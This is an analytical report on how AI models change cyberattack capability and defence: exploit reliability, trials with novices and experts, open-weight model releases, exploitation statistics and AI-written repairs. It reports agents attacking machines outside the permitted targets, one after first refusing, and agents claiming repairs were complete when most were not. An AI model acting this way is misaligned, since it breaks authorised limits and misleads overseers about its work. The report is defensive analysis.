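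This is a problem for anyone who plans to run a model many times and keep the attempt that works. An agent that sets up its own test can pass it without having a working exploit, so the attacker has to try the exploit on an unaltered server, as Taylor recommends. A specialist would do this routinely, but a beginner might not know it was necessary.

*Observations from Running stealmybitcoin.com* (Pavur, 2026) describes a public test of what such people could do. Pavur put the key to $500 in bitcoin on a PHP server with the flaws and invited anyone to steal it. Tens of thousands of people tried, but only two ran the program that could read the key, and only one of them got the key out. Pavur concluded that relatively unskilled attackers with AI could "not yet" exploit this kind of flaw.

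The experiment offers some evidence, but an address in a server log doesn't show how skilled a visitor was or whether they were using a model. Visitors also kept crashing parts of the server, which may have spoiled some promising attempts.

Stronger attackers seem to have needed about a week to exploit PHP2Shell. On 22 October, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported millions of attempts, none of them successful according to German, Dutch and Japanese officials. *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (SC Media UK) reported that a researcher's decoy server had recorded 35 successful break-ins by 26 October, though the researcher had set it up to favour the attackers. The security company Trail of Bits also had an unpublished exploit that its chief executive said worked on standard servers. On 28 October, *PHP2Shell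 breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that China-linked hackers had compromised 24 firewalls.

Defenders have less time when a flaw is easier to exploit. WordPress, the software behind many websites, released a security fix on 17 July 2026. Searchlight Cyber, a security company, published a warning that day but withheld the technical details. Exploit code began to appear within hours, and reports of mass attacks followed on 19 July. Unreliable model output therefore hinders attackers mainly when a flaw is difficult to exploit, and it should hinder them less as models get better at building exploits.

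### Reaching a target where the flaw matters

A working exploit is useless to the group attacking Marrowby Freight if Marrowby doesn't run the vulnerable software, or if the group can't deliver the exploit. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, makes this point about Epoch AI's Firefox attacks. The victim had to visit the attacker's web page, so somebody at Marrowby would first have to follow a link to it.

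The zero-day that Google found in criminal hands in May 2026 had a similar limit. It let attackers get around two-factor authentication, the second check that follows a password, but only if they already had a valid login. Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026) reports that Google and the software's maker disclosed the flaw before the criminals could begin their planned mass attack. An exploit can lose most of its value if the flaw is disclosed before attackers use it.

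Large numbers of vulnerable machines don't remove the problem either. The winner of Pavur's challenge had tailored the exploit to that server's set-up, and the next server might need different work. Attackers are getting better at finding vulnerable servers, though. Greig reports that somebody had built a scanner that remotely identifies servers with the PHP flaws. Marcus Hutchins, a security specialist at Expel, thought several groups probably had target lists ready for a reliable exploit.

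This limit is weakening for attackers who will accept any victim. It is much stronger for a group that wants Marrowby in particular.

### Trials with beginners and specialists

Few published trials compare people who hack with and without a model. The largest is by RAND, an American research organisation, and the UK's AISI commissioned it. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports that 157 people took part between September 2025 and January 2026. A random half had access to leading 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Participants worked through three chains of tasks, each representing an attack from start to finish.

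Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, access to a model raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with a model and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. Most of these differences could be due to chance. Novices benefited most on the first questions, which suggests that the models mainly helped them get started.

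Half of the people with AI access encountered refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages. An unrestricted model would have saved them some time, but refusals alone probably don't explain why even the technical participants failed.

Those results were soon out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The earlier participants had up to eight hours. The researchers included no meaningful hacking knowledge in their instructions and stepped in only when a program got stuck.

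Sperisen and colleagues concluded that anyone able to install Claude Code could now do these tasks. That is reasonable for the challenges they tested, but those challenges had planted solutions and no active defenders. Six months later, Pavur's crowd could use stronger models and still mostly failed to exploit one real flaw on an ordinary server. The re-test is good evidence that basic hacking skill has become less of a barrier, but only weak evidence that a beginner can break into any chosen system.

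A November 2026 study, *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues), tested people on a more open-ended task. The researchers matched 40 participants into 20 pairs by their experience of penetration testing. In each pair, one randomly chosen person could use Claude Code with a DeepSeek model, and the other could use no language model. Participants had eight hours to attack identical networks, each with several internal networks behind outward-facing machines. The researchers also let the agent try once by itself.

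| Result | People with a model | People without | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found a weakness on an internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Valid findings | 15.3 on average | 5.6 on average | 22 |
| Score, weighted by severity | 66 on average | 27 on average | 76 |
| Best individual score | 135 | 158 | n/a |
| Went outside the permitted targets | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |

The person with the model scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, so the benefit was large and widespread. However, someone without a model got the highest score. The agent found many weaknesses by itself but never got past the outer machines. That failure is weak evidence because it comes from a single run, and an agent that got in half the time would have a 50% chance of failing any one run.

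It is still uncertain whether novices or experts gain more from these models. The RAND trial offers tentative evidence that novices do. SecurityBrief UK reports that models sped up the higher-performing teams in a contest run by the training company Hack The Box. The tasks may explain the difference, because a model can help beginners more on easy exercises and experts more on hard ones.

### Attention and judgement

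The agent in Yu and colleagues' study kept working on one web application, finding minor and serious weaknesses that didn't help it get any further. When one participant's agent stalled on the same application, the participant told it to return to another one, and from there it got into the internal network. Another participant accepted the agent's conclusion that no route remained and stopped, while a third rejected a similar conclusion and eventually got in.

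This guidance took a lot of attention. The 20 participants with a model intervened 1,131 times, or about once every eight and a half minutes each. In nearly half of these interventions, they told the agent what to do next. Someone who supervised ten agents this closely would have to intervene about every 51 seconds.

Professional testers report much the same. In Yu and colleagues' survey, 87% of the 159 people who used language models for penetration testing said some human intervention was still necessary. Of the 60 who usually gave the agent a whole goal, 46 still had to step in. The respondents were volunteers and nearly all answered from mainland China, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere.

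Some attackers accept worse results in exchange for doing less work. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes a hacker who sent agents against more than 1,200 websites starting on 25 September and did nothing further. The agents broke into about 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere. The article calls such hackers "AI agent babysitters".

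Setting up the agents takes skill. Sophos, a security company, has seen more criminals in 2026 offering to hire or work with specialists who can use AI for them. Cisco Talos, a security research group, found that the sophistication of attackers who use AI varies widely with their own knowledge.

The need for human judgement is becoming less of a limit inside a network, since the newest closed models completed AISI's hardest cyber range without guidance. There is less evidence that models can decide which victims are worth attacking or which stolen files someone would pay to keep secret.

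### Noise

Agents try many things quickly, and each attempt may leave a trace. They also do things that nobody wanted. In Yu and colleagues' study, people with a model made 505 attempts against machines or networks outside the permitted area, compared with eight by people without one. Four participants accounted for most of the 505, but such attempts were common among the others too. One agent refused to go outside the permitted area, then did so later in the same run.

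An agent that accesses the wrong machine breaks the rules of a penetration test, and in a real attack it gives defenders another chance to notice it. Over a long session, the agent may also stop following an instruction to leave the alarm system alone.

Defenders can also tell serious activity from casual scanning. ELLIO's *wp2shell in the wild under 48 hours from patch to mass exploitation* recommends treating an attempt to create an administrator account as an emergency and a simple probe as useful information. But a security team at a busy company might well miss a working exploit in a flood of bad ones. During the PHP attacks, one laboratory's decoys received more than 50,000 requests from over 600 addresses.

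Models seem to be getting better at avoiding detection only slowly, if at all. Irregular's tests found almost no improvement in this skill between two generations of OpenAI's models, even though their attacks improved.

### Computing power, and computers that belong to someone else

Computing costs no longer do much to prevent small attacks. The hacker in Forlini's article paid about $5,000 for DeepSeek and Claude models, or roughly $50 for each successful break-in. In Yu and colleagues' study, eight hours of model use cost about $7.50 per person. Running large numbers of agents is still expensive, and Epoch AI's failed attempt on Chrome shows that an attacker can run out of money before breaking into a hard target.

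Attackers can rent the hardware that the strongest open-weight models need, so hardware now limits them mainly by making them depend on the companies that rent it out. Those companies can cut off service, just as AI providers can close accounts, and they can do so without knowing what a customer is doing. Pavur's host took the bitcoin challenge offline twice, once because it suspected an attack on the site and once because the server was using too much processing power. A server running many busy agents might attract the same attention.

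An attacker who loses a server can lose the agents, stolen data and control of the victims' machines. There is little public evidence of how often authorities seize servers behind AI-run attacks, or how long the attackers take to recover. An attacker who owns the hardware still needs an internet connection and usually other people's machines to hide behind.

### Getting paid and staying free

Published figures rarely show what AI-assisted attackers earn. Forlini's article, for example, gives a cost of $50 per break-in, but the hacker may have made nothing from most of the 100 companies.

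Direct theft is the simplest way for an attacker to make money. Forlini reports that in October 2026 an attacker used an autonomous model against OpenCode, an AI coding platform. The model got into the accounts of 1.4% of users and spent their money, in some cases as much as $1,700. A ransom from Marrowby could be far larger, but the managers might refuse to pay it, and a bank or cryptocurrency exchange might freeze the money.

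A model can draft the ransom note and translate the negotiations, but it can't make the victim's managers pay or supply trustworthy accomplices. This limit has probably weakened least for extortion. It matters less to someone who only wants to destroy data, although good backups make lasting damage difficult.

There is even less evidence on arrest, and nobody seems to have measured whether AI changes the risk. AI could reduce the risk by letting one person do work that used to need several, which leaves fewer accomplices who might talk. It could also raise the risk, because more victims bring in more investigators and written instructions to an agent are unusually clear evidence of intent. Several of the groups that used AI in 2026 were still careless, leaving servers open with their tools and records on them.

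### One better stage, or ten times as many attempts?

An invented example shows how these limits combine. Suppose an attack has five stages, and each has the following chance of success once the attacker reaches it:

| Stage | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| First entry | 0.3 |
| Gaining privileges | 0.5 |
| Lateral movement | 0.5 |
| Theft | 0.4 |
| Getting paid | 0.2 |

The chance that a whole attempt succeeds is

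0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.006

or 0.6%. Now suppose a model makes first entry certain. The 0.3 becomes 1, and the chance of success rises to 2%. That is a little over three times as high, and no further improvement in first entry can raise it again. In general, perfecting a stage that succeeds with probability *p* multiplies the total by 1/*p*. Even a perfect way of getting paid, the weakest stage here, would only multiply it by five.

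A little help at every stage can raise an attack's overall chance of success just as much. If a model made each stage 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the overall chance would rise to about 3.2%, slightly more than if it perfected only the weakest stage. This supports Saxe's argument that modest help throughout an attack may matter more than a brilliant exploit.

In the calculation, the gain from making more attempts has no such ceiling, because expected successes rise in proportion to attempts. An attacker who makes 100 attempts with a 0.6% chance of success each can expect 0.6 successes, so most such campaigns end with none. If first entry is certain, 100 attempts give two successes on average, and 1,000 give 20.

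That holds only under three assumptions. The first is that the stages are independent, so success at one doesn't change the odds at the next. But a company that is easy to enter is often easy to move around in, so attacks on badly defended companies succeed more often than the averages suggest. The second is that there are enough similar targets. An attacker who begins with the easiest ones will find the next thousand harder. The third is that the defences stay the same, but a thousand attempts are more likely than a hundred to make someone install a fix or block the attacker.

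A shortage of people can also limit an attack group. If entry were certain, 100 of the 1,000 attempts would reach the payment stage. If the group could negotiate with only ten of those companies before the others restored their systems from backups, it would expect two payments instead of 20.

ELLIO's record of the WordPress attacks similarly shows that few real attackers took an attack far. Of the 241 internet addresses that took part, 190 sent an attack, 33 went on to extract data or information about the database, and four went after login details or user roles. Two tried to create administrator accounts, and one tried to install a program for controlling the server. These numbers aren't success rates, because some of those who stopped early may only have been making lists of targets.

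### Novices, organised criminals and states

The same model therefore removes different obstacles for different attackers. The table is a rough judgement, because no study has compared all three groups.

| Limit | Novices | Organised criminals | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable output | May not recognise a false exploit | Can test it or hire someone who can | Have specialists |
| Noise | Often don't know what they reveal | Acceptable in a quick theft | Serious in long-term spying |
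| Reaching a target | Can take any easy victim | Can buy access from other criminals | Often need one particular organisation |
| Computing | Enough for small attacks | Affordable | Minor |
| Attention | Their own time and knowledge | Limits the number of victims | Limited by trusted staff |
| Payment | Few contacts for moving money | Have contacts, but limited capacity | Usually irrelevant to spies |
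| Arrest | High risk if careless | Depends on where they live | Low for staff who stay at home |

Novices have gained the most new abilities but still face the most limits. Sperisen and colleagues think many unpatched systems are already within novices' reach or soon will be. However, a novice who breaks into Marrowby may not know what to steal, how to sell it or how to hide.

Organised criminals probably gain the most in practice. They already have people who can recognise a working exploit and ways of collecting money, so they can use the extra volume a model produces. They also divide up the work, so one specialist can set up agents for many others. Anthropic expects the software that attackers build around a model to become a better sign of danger than their requests to it. A group with a good programmer can improve on the free frameworks.

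States were already the most skilled attackers. The contrast between the attacks on the 24 firewalls and Pavur's bitcoin challenge suggests that expertise and patience can help a lot when an exploit is difficult, whatever part AI played in the firewall attacks. Because spies need to stay hidden, they may benefit more from running a model on their own computers to find flaws than from letting one act on its own in someone else's network.

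## Has harm grown since strong open-weight models appeared, and are defenders keeping up?

Attackers exploited more software flaws in 2026 than in 2025, but much of the recorded rise came before anyone could download GLM-5.3. Nobody has shown how much damage open-weight models have added. Defenders now find flaws much faster. Large software companies are so far coping with the extra work, but volunteer projects are struggling, and users still take a long time to install fixes.

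### GLM-5.3 as a natural experiment

After Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August 2026, anyone with enough hardware could privately run a model that built exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. The release looks like a natural experiment, a single change on a known date whose effect can be measured by comparing the periods before and after it. If attackers had been held back by the lack of a strong private model, exploitation and losses should have risen from September.

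The experiment is weak because so much else changed at the same time. Open-weight models had already improved in June, when GLM-5.2 came out. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. Closed models kept improving over the summer, free agent frameworks spread, and software makers disclosed far more flaws for attackers to study. The experiment also lacks a comparison group, because GLM-5.3 became available worldwide on the same day.

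Those other changes could make GLM-5.3 look more harmful than it was. It could also look less harmful than it was, because attackers need time to set up a new model and victims need time to notice a theft.

### Zero-days before and after the release

Otto reported that Google found attackers exploiting 22 zero-days in August 2026, up from an average of 11 a month earlier that year and eight a month in 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that these figures cover only exploitation it tracks and may change as it learns of older incidents.

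If zero-days turned up independently at an average of 11 a month, a month with 22 or more would occur by chance about once in 450 months. They aren't fully independent, because one attack can use several, but August's total probably wasn't due to chance alone.

GLM-5.3 explains little, if any, of the August peak, because Z.ai restricted the model to selected partners until the weights came out with four days of the month left. GLM-5.2 is a more likely cause, as are closed models, and investigators may also have got better at spotting attacks. Figures for September onwards would be better evidence of GLM-5.3's effect.

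Google's other count includes flaws that already had fixes. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026) in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*. The monthly rate therefore rose by about two-thirds. Google's researchers attributed the rise to attackers quickly exploiting dangerous flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days". They thought attackers might find it easier to have a model analyse published fixes than to look for new flaws.

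That explanation is hard to reconcile with 22 zero-days in August. Google may have learned of some of them after September, or the two reports may use different counting methods.

### Flaws found, flaws exploited and damage done

The number of flaws people find has grown much faster than the number attackers use. The table combines Google's counts, the FBI's loss figure for 2025, and figures from *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026), a post by the security research group Cisco Talos.

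| What was counted | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed, all software | 5,045 in January 2026 | 10,740 in August 2026 |
| Microsoft's monthly advisories | About 100 before June 2026 | 975 in September, 1,415 in October |
| Exploited flaws | 127 in 2025 | 141 in January–August 2026 |
| Exploited zero-days | 8 a month in 2025 | 11 a month earlier in 2026; 22 in August |
| Reported losses | $20.9 billion in 2025 (FBI) | No comparable total yet |

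Dontje attributes the surge in disclosed flaws to AI models searching decades of old code in widely used software. Over a year, the number of disclosed flaws rose by 105%, while the number that attackers are known to have exploited rose by 37%. The share known to have been exploited therefore fell by about a third. By 20 October, attackers had exploited only three of the 975 flaws in Microsoft's September advisories, though they may exploit others later.

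A doubling of disclosed flaws is thus poor evidence that the internet has become twice as dangerous. Many of these flaws had existed for years, and the people reporting them are mostly trying to get them fixed. But a 37% rise in exploited flaws is still substantial.

### Black October

In October 2026 software makers disclosed so many critical flaws that people began calling the month "Black October". *Black October* (Between The Hacks, 2026), by a security blogger, reviews the main cases and finds that they had little in common except that they caused alarm.

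Attackers did exploit a flaw in Brotli, a component that many programs use to decompress data, and the US government added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on 27 October. A program was at risk only if it contained a vulnerable version of Brotli and decompressed data that an attacker could supply. PHP2Shell also led to break-ins. Amazon's sensors recorded attempts starting on 17 October, four days before the flaws became public, so somebody apparently knew about them before defenders had a fix.

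By contrast, Broadcom, which makes VMware's software for running virtual computers, published a "critical" advisory that included flaws rated as high as 9.8 out of 10 and another rated 2.7. When it published the advisory, it knew of no attacks on any of them. A company that read only the headline might have treated the flaw rated 2.7 as an emergency.

The worst loss of the month, at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, had no obvious connection to these flaws. Binance lost $6.34 billion in assets, according to Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026) in *Cybersecurity Monday*, which equals 30% of all the losses people reported to the FBI in 2025. But the size of a theft doesn't show whether the thieves used a model, and Lambert points out that cryptocurrency companies were suffering huge thefts long before strong open-weight models appeared.

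Neither governments nor insurers seem to have published a total for losses since August. The FBI published its 2025 figures in 2026, so comparable figures for this period probably won't come out until 2027.

Outages are an even worse measure of attacks. On 13 November a fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped every flight in the United States, and Microsoft, United Airlines and several banks had outages at around the same time. *Why Everything Is Suddenly Breaking All at Once* (Thompson, 2026) attributes the failures mostly to organisations rushing to install security fixes. Nanos and colleagues likewise trace the grounded flights to a router upgrade. Some analysts thought the number of outages was normal and journalists were paying more attention.

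Very little of this damage can be attributed to open-weight models, because in most cases investigators don't know which model the attackers used or whether the attack would have happened without it. Some attackers do use open-weight models. One turned to a DeepSeek model when Western services refused to help, and the system behind the attacks on French websites ran some of its models on the attackers' own machines.

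### What each side predicted

Lambert, an AI researcher, has argued against restricting open-weight models since the week Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In an April podcast episode on *Interconnects*, Lambert called the reaction "fearmongering" and warned that a broad policy against open models could leave defenders less prepared.

In the autumn Lambert went further, writing that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April. He thought there would have been more incidents, with risk rising faster but not jumping suddenly. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached about the same ability as Mythos, its weights had been out for over a month, and not much seemed to have changed.

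Black October followed, and on 25 October Lambert and a co-host asked in *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (2026) whether they had been wrong. Five days later Lambert largely stood by the argument but was nervous about it. Lambert wrote that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive change that the whole software industry would have to make in a hurry. Lambert also gave more credit to the safety researchers who had predicted a period of instability but not collapse.

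The original argument is weakest where it reasons from August back to April. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, defenders had spent nearly five months using Mythos Preview to look for flaws. A leak in April would have given attackers the same ability against software that nobody had yet checked in this way. The restriction that Lambert thought mattered less may therefore partly explain why September was relatively quiet.

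The most alarming forecasts have not come true either. Lambert quotes the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got Mythos, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who predicted "chaos". Attackers have now had a model roughly comparable to Mythos for three months, and basic services have not collapsed. Wiblin and Mowshowitz could fairly reply that they meant what would have happened in April, but that is almost impossible to test.

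In April, Anthropic predicted that such abilities would soon spread, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely, and that the consequences "could be severe". The abilities spread in less than five months, but it is harder to judge whether the consequences have been severe. In September, Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increased what malicious users could do, though they added that the model could also help defenders. Their tests support the claim about ability but did not measure harm.

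CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, gave a similar warning on 1 September, though about agents, not open weights. He said the Hugging Face break-in had stayed limited only because the agents had a limited goal, and that security tools had not stopped them (Alspach, 2026, *George Kurtz’s 5 Boldest AI Statements At CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2026*). Kurtz wanted defenders to have the strongest AI models too, which CrowdStrike was starting to sell. The agent-run attacks that Google and Switzerland reported in November support his general warning.

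CrowdStrike has been calmer about particular flaws. On 23 October it published an analysis titled *Obstacles to Weaponizing PHP2Shell Likely Constrain Immediate Widespread Exploitation*. That forecast held up well, since the break-ins confirmed over the next few days were few and targeted.

One of the more modest forecasts has been the most accurate. In April, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) predicted that attackers would more often exploit known flaws that users had not yet fixed. Google reported much the same thing five months later.

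So far, events look more like the acceleration Lambert described than a disaster, but three months is a short time. Whether harm has grown also does not settle what governments should do. A July column in Lawfare treated the danger as serious but concluded that keeping such models from criminals was "an unwinnable battle", so governments should put more effort into securing their systems.

### What Project Glasswing gained

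Project Glasswing gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview 143 days before GLM-5.3's weights were released. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. These discoveries protect users only once the vulnerabilities are fixed, and it is unclear how many have been.

Large companies seem to be coping. Microsoft's advisories have gone from about 100 a month to more than 1,400, but Dontje describes the pressure on big suppliers as manageable for now. Open-source projects, which much of the internet depends on, are in more trouble because a few volunteers may have to check every report, leaving them less time to write fixes.

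AI also makes it riskier to handle a new flaw in the usual way, in which the finder tells the maker privately and traditionally allows 90 days for a fix. This works best when nobody else is likely to find the flaw in the meantime. In Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, GLM-5.3 rediscovered the same unpublished flaw in one attempt after another, so someone else using AI may find such a flaw before the 90 days are up.

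Dontje expects the number of new vulnerability reports to fall once defenders have worked through the limited supply of old code. This seems plausible for software that changes slowly. For other software, a decline depends on developers catching new flaws before release, which is why Talos wants them to build AI checks into the way they write software.

### Can models repair as well as they attack?

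Finding flaws helps defenders only if someone can fix them, and models are less reliable at fixing flaws than at finding them. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) asked one AI agent to submit an exploit for each flaw and another to submit a repair. They scored the results with programs they had written and checked.

The first comparison used 209 publicly known flaws in how programs handle memory. An attack passed if it reproduced signs of exploitation. A repair passed if the program still built and those signs disappeared.

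| Model | Successful attacks | Successful repairs | Repair minus attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 (96%) | 178 (85%) | −11.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 (80%) | 120 (57%) | −22.5 points |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 (77%) | 175 (84%) | +6.7 points |

GPT-5.3-Codex's small advantage in repair could be chance. The two OpenAI models ran in the same agent software, and the newer one managed 40 more attacks but only three more repairs, though two models are too few to show a trend. The gap between attack and repair was widest for Opus 4.7 on 20 flaws in which a program keeps using memory it has already freed. It succeeded at all 20 attacks but only 11 repairs.

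Models' training data may have included the fixes for public flaws, so Heldt and colleagues also used five nonpublic environments. Four involved flaws the researchers had investigated themselves, some of which still had no fix, and the fifth was a variant they had constructed. The researchers tested seven combinations of model and agent software. Scores ranged from 0 to 1, with partial credit.

Repair scored higher than attack in two of the five environments (0.50 to 0.33 and 0.38 to 0.32). Attack scored higher in the other three (0.19 to 0, 0.33 to 0 and 0.60 to 0.08). Attack and repair were scored differently, so these gaps don't measure exactly how much easier attacking is. Repair also scored higher in two further environments, which were built around weaknesses in cryptography. Whether attack or repair does better seems to depend heavily on the kind of flaw.

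GLM-5.3 scored 0.59 at attack, almost the same as Claude Opus 5's 0.60. It also had the highest repair score of the seven models, at 0.32. This somewhat supports Z.ai's argument that small security teams benefit from having the model, although 0.32 is still a poor score.

The agents also overstated their successes in the nonpublic environments, where they claimed a complete repair in 12 cases with known scores but fell short in nine. Attackers also get exploits that only appear to work, but they can find out by trying them on a real server, while a defender may not discover a bad repair until somebody breaks in. Telling the agents where in the code to look raised repair scores in three of the five environments. Structured instructions for checking their own work made a difference in only one of nine comparisons.

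Some repairs blocked one exploit but not others. Heldt and colleagues looked at 524 intervals in which the original exploit no longer worked and the software did not change between tests. In 92 of them (18%), another exploit still succeeded. During some of these intervals the defending agent was still working, and many came from the same sessions, so 18% isn't the failure rate of finished fixes.

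The researchers also let the two sides take turns, and the attacker could read each repair. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender moved first and changed the code. That count may overstate the attacker's success, because a repair that broke the program also counted as a win for the attacker, and the researchers examined only five rounds in detail. In at least one of those five, the attacking agent read a repair that had stopped the first exploit and later got past it.

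All these agents worked without human help. A software company would normally have someone review and test a repair before releasing it, which should catch many of the failures. The study is a good reason to keep that review, even when a company has 1,400 flaws to fix in a month.

### Getting the fix to the user

After someone finds a flaw, the software's maker has to confirm it and then write, test and release a fix, which every user has to install. Until a user installs the fix, their computer is still vulnerable. It may be in more danger after the release, because the fix shows attackers where to look.

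Early in 2026, an autonomous research agent from Hacktron AI found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust software. Greig reports that one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within seven. Although a defender's AI found the flaw first, customers who waited a week to update were at greater risk than if nobody had found it. But in that case, attackers might eventually have found it before a fix existed.

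Defenders who take a week to patch a flaw are often too late. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Figures like this cover only the flaws that attackers use, which are a small minority.

Installing every update immediately isn't safe either. Nicole Perlroth, a cybersecurity expert, told Thompson that every organisation's systems are different and that a fix usually breaks something. If Marrowby Freight's two IT staff install an update on the day it comes out, the update itself may stop the lorries.

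They can't study every flaw before deciding. At two minutes each, just reading Microsoft's October advisories would take 47 hours. Many won't concern software that Marrowby uses, and one update can fix many flaws. Between The Hacks recommends starting with systems that strangers can reach from the internet and flaws that attackers are already using. This is sensible, but it depends on somebody else having noticed the attacks first. Three of the 975 flaws in September's advisories turned out to matter within weeks, and Marrowby had no sure way of knowing in advance which ones.
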